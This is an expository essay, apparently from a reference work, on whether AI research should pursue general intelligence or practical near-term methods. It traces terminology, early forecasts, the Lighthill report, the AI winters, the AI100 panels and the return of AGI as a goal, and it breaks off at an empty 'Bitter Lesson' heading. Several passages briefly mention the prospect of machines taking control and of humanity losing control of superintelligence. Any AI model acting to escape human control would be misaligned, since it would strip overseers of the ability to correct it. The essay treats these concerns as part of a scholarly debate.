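# Should AI research aim at general machine intelligence or at near-term practical methods?

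## The question and the terms in which it is argued

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people use their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Its researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about what to aim for. Some want a machine with roughly the whole range of human mental ability, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The field's founders proposed their 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Other researchers want methods that solve specific problems now, whether or not those methods bring a general machine any closer.

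In late 2026 the largest companies state the bigger goal openly. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a statement from August 2026, Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people will be able to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years, and listed the ways Meta is building a personal version of it for everyone. Mion (2026) covered the statement that month in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post of November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the ChatGPT maker, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." They also asked for limits on how far superintelligence should outstrip people.

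Many academic researchers put other goals ahead of AGI. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, sixteen researchers from universities, companies and institutes argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should have many specific goals instead of one distant one (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% of the 475 respondents, who were mostly academics, ranked an acceptable balance of risk and benefit above the direct pursuit of AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

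### The terms

Six terms do most of the work in this argument, and some of them name things that nobody has built.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | A machine that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do | The strongest language models are the disputed case | Disputed |
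| Human-level AI | The older name for the same goal, common before "AGI" spread in the 2000s | The same disputed case | Disputed |
| Transformative AI | AI whose effect on society would be comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind | None yet | No |
| Superintelligence | AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks | None yet | No |
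| Specialised system | A system for one task or a narrow family of tasks | A chess program | Yes, for decades |
| General-purpose model | One model that people use for many unrelated tasks | The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Yes |

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it draft a contract, explain a blood test or write software on request. Whether the best of these models already amount to AGI depends on the definition. Definitions differ over which tasks count and over whether the machine must already do them or only be able to learn them. OpenAI's charter uses an economic test, under which AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. In 2023, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay titled "Artificial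 General Intelligence Is Already Here". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) attribute such announcements to confusion over an overloaded term. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can conclude that language models already qualify, while someone who uses the test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak would first need to see a machine make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

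Breadth and strength are different properties. A chess program that beats every living player but can do nothing else is very strong and not at all general. A general-purpose model is broad, but on a given task it may do worse than a competent person or far better than any person. Superintelligence requires both breadth and strength. "Transformative" refers only to consequences. The steam engine had no intelligence but helped to remake the world, and a collection of specialised systems could in principle do the same.

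"Near-term practical methods" describes a way of judging research rather than a kind of machine. For example, a program might read mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to screen for breast cancer, and score how likely each one is to show a tumour. Its developers want to know how many cancers radiologists find with and without it, how many healthy women they call back unnecessarily, and how many hours of reading it saves. They judge the work by these results. Whether the program is also a step towards general intelligence doesn't affect that judgment or give radiologists a reason to stop using it.

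A mammogram reader is both near-term practical work and a specialised system, but the two do not always go together. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, and checks whether the letters are accurate and save time, is doing near-term practical work with a very general tool. Conversely, a laboratory may build a program that only plays games and regard it purely as a step towards AGI.

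On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, which gives readers another reason to check what a label covers. The new term keeps the old meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Both the mammogram reader and a program that suggests films fit that description. Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, as Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*

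When the State Department describes one of its programmes as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", readers can tell only that the programme concerns AI, not how capable that AI is. Usage is already inconsistent. Giella found both names on federal websites, California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu of California wants Congress to reserve the new term for models that have reached superintelligence in the usual sense or are close to it. Spelling helps somewhat to distinguish the two meanings, since the government writes two capitalised words and the technology industry usually writes one.

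Companies also stretch the word "superintelligence", though less drastically. One of Zuckerberg's examples of personal superintelligence is an agent that plans recipes for a parent and child to bake at the weekend and orders the ingredients. This is useful, but a general-purpose model well short of superintelligence can do it.

### Four claims that the debate runs together

People who argue about AGI are often arguing about several of these at once:

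1. General intelligence in a machine is possible.
2. It is near.
3. It would be good to build.
4. It is the right thing for researchers to aim at.

Different evidence bears on each claim. Whether AGI is possible is a question for theory, and whether it is near is a matter of forecasting. Whether it would be good depends on its likely effects and on what one values. Whether research should aim at it is a question of strategy, about how a community should divide limited time, money and computing power among its goals.

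Whether AGI is possible, near or desirable are separate questions, except that anything near must also be possible. A neuroscientist may see no reason in principle why a machine could not match a brain, and still expect the job to take a century. Someone else could think AGI would be good to have but impossible to build, like a perpetual-motion machine. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks superintelligence is coming soon, and his company is building it. Giella reports that Wang also finds it hard to imagine people keeping control alongside a version a thousand times more capable than they are.

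The claim about aims is the one that people most often try to win by arguing for something else. Suppose AGI would be wonderful. It might still be a poor target, if researchers who chase something so loosely specified end up running experiments that cannot fail, and this is part of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear. Suppose it is two years away. A university department with a sliver of a large company's computing power might reasonably conclude that it should study something the company will neglect. Or suppose that AGI would on balance be bad for the world: a person could believe this and still want careful researchers to aim at it, on the theory that careless ones will otherwise get there first. (That last theory has obvious dangers of its own, since every group tends to count itself among the careful.)

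A "north-star goal" is a single distant goal by which a whole field chooses its directions. The phrase suggests that AGI could be the right aim even if it is unreachable, since sailors steered by the North Star without expecting to arrive. Goldfeder and colleagues instead require a goal to be feasible, because they doubt that a goal which theory rules out is a useful guide. Whether AGI is feasible depends on what "general" means. They reject AGI as incoherent if it means being good at every computable task, because a system with finite resources that spreads its effort over endless tasks can give almost none to each. They are not sceptics about powerful AI, however, and do not deny that machines could outdo people at everything people consider important.

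A researcher who says "my work is not about that" is making a claim that can be checked by looking at the work, whereas saying that the field should not be about that also covers other people's work and needs an argument. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the sixteen signatories of the 2025 conference paper, has made both kinds of statement. In an interview that Hendrix (2025) published as *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Mitchell recalled working at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people, not to build AGI. In the same interview, Mitchell argued that talk of AGI sidelines questions about what assistive technology does. That second claim is about the field, and someone may reject it while accepting Mitchell's account of the company's work.

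Researchers' own work can also differ from what they think the field should do. A plant scientist who trains a program to spot blight on potato leaves may be glad that other people are trying to build AGI. An engineer at a company that is trying to build it may think that the field devotes too much of its effort to that goal. So we can't tell how many researchers think that nobody should aim at AGI by counting those who work on something else.

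### Four positions

Most participants hold some version of one of the following.

- Researchers should aim at general intelligence, or at the superintelligence beyond it, because of what such a machine could do for people. Zuckerberg is a clear case, expecting invention, from new drugs to new businesses, to be its greatest contribution and wanting everyone to have access to it.
- Researchers should pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals, and should stop ranking work by its distance from AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold this view, and add that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.
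- Researchers should build systems that far exceed people at particular important tasks, and should give up generality as the measure of progress. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, call their target Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence and want the field to judge systems by how fast they learn new tasks.
- Nobody should build general intelligence or superintelligence, at least for now, because it is too dangerous. Around the start of December 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, as Giella reports.

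These positions rest on different claims in the list, which is one reason their holders often talk past each other. Zuckerberg asserts that superintelligence is close and that it will be good if ordinary people can direct it, and Meta's research aims follow from that. Sanders has to agree that superintelligence is possible, since there is little point in banning what nobody can make, but he and Zuckerberg disagree about whether it would be good. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that people use the word "AGI" as though they had agreed on a goal when they have not. This objection requires no view on whether or when AGI could be built, and a breakthrough next month would not obviously answer it.

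Goldfeder and colleagues call for a more ambitious kind of specialisation than that of the mammogram reader, which is specialised in the everyday sense that it does one job and someone has to build another program for the next. They want a system that could learn any important human task, become better at it than people, and also take on tasks people cannot do at all. Such a system would meet many definitions of AGI and some definitions of superintelligence. Their goal is therefore much closer in ambition to Zuckerberg's than to that of a laboratory that builds tools for radiologists, even though both they and the laboratory would say that they are not trying to build AGI.

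Some people fit more than one position on the list. Altman and Brockman want OpenAI to keep building smarter systems, which puts them with Zuckerberg, but they also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its own future. Under their proposal, companies would agree on a ceiling for how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would raise it as safety methods improve. They did not propose where the first ceiling should be, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, or who would check that companies respect it. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much their position differs in practice from simply aiming at superintelligence.

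## How general intelligence fell out of favour as an aim and came back

The founders of AI openly aimed at general intelligence, and several expected to see it within their careers. By the 1990s most of their successors had stopped discussing the goal in public, and many avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Interest in the goal revived after 2005, first among a few people at the edge of the field and then at some of the world's richest companies.

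### The early predictions

In 1958, two years after the Dartmouth workshop, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published four predictions in the journal *Operations Research*. They wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In the same period, computers would write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon went further in a 1965 book on automation, writing that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do".

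Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

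| Forecast | Who and when | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer proves an important new theorem | Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1968 | A program at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Machines can do any work a person can do | Simon, 1965 | 1985 | Did not happen by then; much physical work is still beyond machines |
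| Researchers have substantially solved AI | Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, so roughly the 1990s | Did not happen by then |
| A machine has an average person's general intelligence | Minsky, as *Life* quoted him in 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen by then |

These forecasts had some basis. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. A few years earlier, computers had done little except arithmetic. Someone who extrapolated from that progress could expect a computer chess champion by 1968.

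Progress slowed because the programs worked by searching. They tried the possible steps, then the steps that could follow each of those, and so on. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means examining about 35^4 positions, or 1.5 million. Looking eight moves ahead means examining about 35^8, or more than two trillion, and a computer 35 times as fast can look only one move further ahead in the same time. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion. It explains why a program that did well on a small demonstration so often failed on a larger problem of the same kind.

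### The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report

During the 1960s much of the money for American AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department. Its managers picked people they trusted and mostly let them choose their own problems, which suited researchers with distant goals. Congress made this much harder in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress softened the wording a year later, but by then programme managers had started to ask for results they could defend.

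The Mansfield Amendment applied to all military research, not just AI, and its supporters wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science. AI laboratories would therefore have faced some of the pressure towards near-term practical work even if their founders had made no predictions.

The agency's programme on understanding speech, which ran from 1971 to 1976, illustrates the new regime. The agency set numerical targets, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and a program called Harpy at Carnegie Mellon University met them. The agency still declined to pay for a successor. Harpy could handle only sentences that fitted a narrow, fixed grammar, which an officer in the field was unlikely to stick to.

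In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, which the council published in 1973, Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work and gave each a letter:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines for definite practical jobs, such as recognising printed characters or controlling industrial equipment.
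- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** computer models that help biologists and psychologists to understand brains and behaviour.
- **B, building robots:** machines and programs with general, humanlike abilities such as coordinating hand and eye or solving problems. Lighthill also called this the "bridge" activity, because its defenders said that it connected automation with the study of the brain.

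Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling were respectable, although both had disappointed. He condemned robot building, which was meant to connect the two, because he thought neither engineers nor biologists had got much from it. General methods of problem-solving kept running into the combinatorial explosion, and the programs that did well relied on knowledge of a particular subject that their programmers had put in by hand. After some 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club. Lighthill expected the field to split, with automation joining engineering and brain modelling joining biology and psychology.

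Lighthill was arguing against general intelligence as a research aim, as well as complaining about slow progress. The historian Jon Agar, who re-examined the episode in 2020, traced the argument to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. John McCarthy, one of the organisers at Dartmouth, objected that Lighthill had left out what AI researchers were actually studying. McCarthy thought problem-solving was a subject of its own, which could be studied without an application and without reference to brains. If he was right, the failure to build a bridge between applications and brain research does not count against the field. His objection did not persuade the council, which cut its support, and for the rest of the decade British AI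 survived at only a few universities.

People later called the mid-1970s the first "AI winter", a period when funding and confidence collapsed after unmet promises.

### Expert systems

Researchers regained funding by giving up generality and building expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify blood infections and recommend antibiotics, and could do nothing else. In a 1979 evaluation, outside experts rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to check that customers' computer orders contained all the right parts, and estimated that XCON saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

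Companies rushed to buy such systems, along with expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation, a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and converse. At the 1984 meeting of the field's main scientific society, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Minsky and Roger Schank, who had seen an earlier collapse, warned that inflated expectations would lead to another.

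The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same software. Expert systems gave absurd answers to questions slightly outside their subject, and companies had to keep paying people to revise the rules. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, far short of its original goals.

Researchers' failure to deliver the general intelligence they had promised explains the loss of funding in the 1970s AI winter fairly well. It is also commonly blamed for the 1980s winter, but expert systems were highly specialised, and disavowing general intelligence would not have helped the people selling them. Even so, many researchers came out of the second winter more wary of pursuing general intelligence and of calling their field "artificial intelligence".

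### New names and a professional norm

The British government's Alvey programme, which began in 1983, had already funded AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which avoided association with the Lighthill report. After the second winter, more researchers described their work as machine learning, pattern recognition, computational intelligence or informatics. In 2005 John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* that computer scientists had avoided the term AI "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers".

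Some of the new names were not chosen to hide a connection with AI. Arthur Samuel used "machine learning" in 1959, long before anybody had a reason to hide that connection, and the term describes a method that AI researchers often did not use. "Informatics" is an ordinary European word for computer science, so it was a natural choice for the school Edinburgh formed in 1998 by merging its AI, cognitive science and computer science departments. Many people also changed their work as well as its name. Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI robotics, complained in 1995 that the field had turned from general intelligence to specialised tools.

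In a 1983 paper, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn had described something similar in other sciences, which he called "boundary-work". Scientists draw a line between themselves and people they want the public to see as unscientific. They do it to win authority, shut out rivals or protect their independence, and they move the line as the occasion requires. Gieryn's best example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science in two ways, neither of them false, depending on whom he needed to distinguish himself from. He presented it as practical and useful when he competed with the clergy for public esteem, but when he competed with engineers he presented it as pure theory that a merely practical person could not supply.

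In AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research, AI researchers Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell wrote that other computer scientists were often sceptical of AI after the AI winters, and that even many machine learning researchers avoided calling their work AI, preferring to stress its rigorous statistics. By their account, people in AI "learned to be careful" and left talk of the field's long-term future to outsiders, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

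This matches Gieryn's idea closely. Other computer scientists treated AI as less than respectable science, statistical researchers distanced themselves from it, and the AI community in turn distanced itself from the futurists. But people who have made bad forecasts also have an honest reason to stop making them, and "learned to be careful" could describe either that or a wish to protect their reputation. Russell has argued for years that the field neglects the dangers of its own success, so he is not neutral on this question. Conitzer and Russell also found a separate source of the aversion among researchers who study present harms such as discrimination. Some of these researchers suspected companies of playing up extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to distract from damage already done. Their objection was to the companies and had little to do with protecting AI's reputation.

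The forecasts that researchers disapproved of can help distinguish their motives. If they had learned from the winters that nobody can predict AI, they should have found "not for centuries" as embarrassing as "within twenty years". If they were protecting their reputation, only the second forecast would have damaged it.

### What the field's representatives wrote, 2009 to 2026

In 2008 the AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Most of its 25 members met at Asilomar, California, on February 21 and 22, 2009. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and to consider "human-level" abilities, the fear that people might lose control of machines, and the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good had proposed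 in the 1960s, in which machines design ever better machines.

In their interim report that August, the chairs described the panel as "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". Its members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was coming, but they wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. The chairs' description is an example of boundary-work, because they identified a view by the kind of people who hold it. Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, also held this view. Conitzer and Russell quote him as saying in 1951, "We should have to expect the machines to take control."

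Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel and by then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known statement of the norm in March 2015. Ng told a conference that worrying about evil killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The point was that dangerous machines were too remote for anyone to do useful work on them yet, not that they were impossible. Russell replied in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a project to move everyone to Mars without any thought of what they would breathe.

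Ng's remark about Mars is itself a confident forecast. Many researchers repeated it with approval, whereas a field that had merely learned not to predict would have found it as awkward as Minsky's. In private they were less sure. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent among the hundred most-cited researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Only 29 of the hundred answered, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Still, Mars was a strange comparison for something that might happen before their students retired. This gap between public and private views is fairly good evidence that researchers dismissed general intelligence partly to protect their reputations.

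The 2009 panel also led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). According to AI100, Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too big for a single study and proposed one lasting a century, which Stanford University accepted in 2014. A new panel writes a report about every five years.

Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the 2016 panel, which found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". It described AI as a set of technologies tailored to particular tasks, and said each application took years of research and careful construction.

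The next panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, reported in September 2021 and was less dismissive, treating the prospects for more general AI as one of its standing questions. Its members wrote that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems" and classed all the leading applications of the day as narrow. But they also saw real progress towards generality, such as systems that could learn from unlabelled data and then apply what they had learned to new tasks.

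On November 10, 2026, a panel under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford published the third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Wooldridge as saying that powerful general-purpose tools had gone since 2021 "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions, including that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that "few people predicted where AI would be today, even five years ago".

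None of the twelve conclusions mentions AGI or recommends it as a goal. The panel accepted that general-purpose tools have arrived, but that doesn't mean it endorsed the aims of the companies that made them. It also reported that scaling, which improves models mainly by using more data and computing power, is running into shortages of both. Its members complained that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI.

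Younger people replacing older ones does not fully explain the change in tone, since seven members of the 2008-09 panel, including Horvitz, Selman and Stone, also served on the panel behind AAAI's 2025 report, which gave AGI its own chapter. Another of the seven, Alan Mackworth, chaired the chapter on robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It mentions "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building such machines with human-level performance or better. Nine years earlier, Stone's panel thought superhuman robots were probably impossible.

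### Outsiders, investors and the return of the goal

Around 2002, Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book about machines with general abilities, and a former colleague, Shane Legg, suggested "artificial general intelligence". They needed a new term for the field's old goal because "AI" had come to mean specialised software. Some other researchers dropped the name "AI" to get away from that goal. Goertzel and others held a workshop on AGI near Washington in 2006 and the first full AGI conference at the University of Memphis in 2008.

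Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that they met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences", and that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put a person on the lunatic fringe. Academics who defied this professional norm could also have trouble getting grants and jobs. DeepMind's founders could carry on despite the ridicule because their money came from private investors.

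In 2013 DeepMind showed that a single method could learn to play seven Atari video games from the images on the screen. Google bought the company in 2014, and by 2015 DeepMind had extended the demonstration to 49 games. This was a long way from general intelligence, but the researchers had not written a separate program for each game.

OpenAI followed in December 2015, nine months after Ng's remark about Mars. It was a non-profit laboratory whose founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk. In their first announcement they discussed the possible benefits and harms of "human-level AI". Their backers pledged a billion dollars, which made it harder to dismiss the goal as one that only futurists took seriously.

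Large language models then revived interest in the goal more than any argument had. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was built on a successor to GPT-3, to the public in November 2022. In March 2023 *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by a group at Microsoft, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, was one of its authors.

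Other academics also became willing to speculate. Conitzer and Russell mention the leading researchers who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. They add that only five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with plain-English instructions, such as telling it to sound like a peaceful, ethical and wise person. Developers were doing this by 2022.

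Once general intelligence was a respectable goal again, some of the people pursuing it began to dislike the term "AGI". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that it was imprecise and had collected "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype", and that he preferred "powerful AI". Altman told the television channel CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would build general intelligence, but admitted that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it (Hanna and Bender 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). By mid-2025 he was talking about personal superintelligence instead. At the White House in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming very soon but that the goal was superintelligence.

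Amodei's complaint about science fiction sounds a lot like the 2009 panel's. But the researchers of the 1990s had given up the goal along with the word, or at least said they had, while Amodei and Altman kept the goal and looked for better ways to describe it. They had an intellectual reason, since people were using "AGI" to mean different things, and a commercial one. If a company promises AGI, people will ask whether it has built it, whereas "powerful AI" can keep getting more powerful. Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist who reject the whole project, think this vagueness has served the companies all along by attracting money and helping executives avoid accountability.

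Not everyone shared the unease, and it did not last at OpenAI. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Brockman, closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the aims and workings of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, so its score on the same test depended heavily on the software the testers used with it.

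Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how the term's meaning loosened as it moved from technical papers into public use. Legg and Goertzel had wanted a precise label for an unpopular goal, but the term has lost much of its precision because it became popular.

### Sceptical forecasts that events have overtaken

Lighthill's forecast that AI would split into separate practical and scientific fields held up well for about forty years, but it no longer does. One general-purpose model can help an engineer write control software and a biologist analyse an experiment, and robots were not needed to connect the two fields. Lighthill was right, however, that general problem-solving methods with little knowledge would not get far. Much of the breadth of language models comes from the huge quantity of human knowledge they absorb from text, which nobody had a way to give a machine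 in 1973.

The 2016 panel described AI as a set of tools that each take years to build, which was accurate at the time. An office worker can now put a general-purpose model to a new use in an afternoon. The 2021 panel classified every leading application as narrow, but that was accurate for an even shorter time, since ChatGPT appeared fourteen months later. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge planned to end a November talk on the new report by asking why the field's insiders had underestimated scaling.

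Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars worked only if capable and dangerous machines were too far off to study. Researchers can now study such risks in systems that people use every day, whatever they conclude about killer robots. Events have not refuted the 2009 panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, since neither has happened, but it has become harder to treat these questions as matters only for science-fiction authors.

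Sceptics have kept making the same mistake over shorter periods. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin said his explainer from earlier that year on why people expected AGI later was perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

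Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, expecting progress slightly too soon. Todd reckons that a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. That is a much better record than Simon's or Minsky's, but it covers only 18 months, while the forecasts that embarrassed the field in the 1960s were mostly for ten years or more.

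## The case for aiming at general intelligence

Nils Nilsson, who complained in 1995 that AI had turned to specialised tools, had spent years trying to raise money for general-purpose robots. Potential sponsors would ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" Nilsson (2010) recalled in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that his answer, that it would be general-purpose, seldom satisfied those with a specific problem to solve. Advocates of general intelligence make a stronger case when they argue that one general machine would be cheaper than thousands of specialised ones, that general methods work better in the long run, that intelligence is worth understanding for its own sake, and that a general machine could speed up research in every field.

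### One machine for thousands of jobs

In a 2005 article, Nilsson asked his colleagues to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs pass it when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's sample of these jobs, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of them, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, ranked this test as more demanding than making a cup of coffee, which Wozniak proposed, or earning a university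 degree.

The employment test alone is not a reason to build a general machine, because many specialised programs could pass it together. Nilsson argued separately for "general-purpose, educable systems", which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. His argument is that building one such system and teaching it many jobs would take less effort than building a program for each job. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,500 jobs and a specialised program for each costs $10 million, or $15 billion in all. If one educable system costs $9 billion to build and $1 million per job to teach, the total is $10.5 billion. The educable system is cheaper once the number of jobs exceeds F/(c − t), where F is the cost of building it, t is the cost of teaching it one job and c is the cost of one specialised program. In this example, the threshold is 1,000 jobs.

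IBM's Watson shows why adapting a specialised program to a new task can take so much work. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but moving it to insurance or call centres would have required a lot of reprogramming. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. They adopted Nilsson's goal for their roadmap to AGI.

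Alan Turing had made a similar argument for the computer. Nilsson's (2008) lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, quote Turing's remark that one universal machine would replace "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs", leaving only the "office work" of programming it. Turing was right that one machine could do many jobs, but programming became one of the world's largest industries. Similarly, an educable system saves little work if it takes years to teach it each job.

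In 2005 nobody knew F, the cost of building an educable machine, and any amount of money might not have been enough. A company that bought an expert system in 1985 instead of waiting for such a machine made the right decision. Language models have since made Nilsson's argument much stronger. Training one is very expensive, but teaching it many office tasks takes a few typed sentences. However, t, the cost of teaching a task, also has to include checking the machine's work, which may cost more than the teaching if only an expert can do it.

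In his 1995 article, Nilsson proposed "habile" systems, which would learn to use specialised tools as people do. He did not think a general machine had to be the best at everything. An accountant divides more slowly than a calculator but knows what to divide and what to do with the answer. Many language models now work this way, using a search engine or running a program when a task requires it. This makes the choice between general and specialised systems less stark, because better tools make a habile system more useful.

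The computer scientists Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected human-level AI as a goal. They pointed out that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds and that "human cognition is not in short supply." Nilsson replied that machines would be cheaper than people, however many people there were, and that this would sustain an irresistible urge to build them. The point about birds also doesn't apply to the employment test, which requires only that the work gets done. But Nilsson's reply is only a prediction that companies will want such machines, and it doesn't show that everyone else should welcome them, especially the paralegals they would replace.

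### The Bitter Lesson

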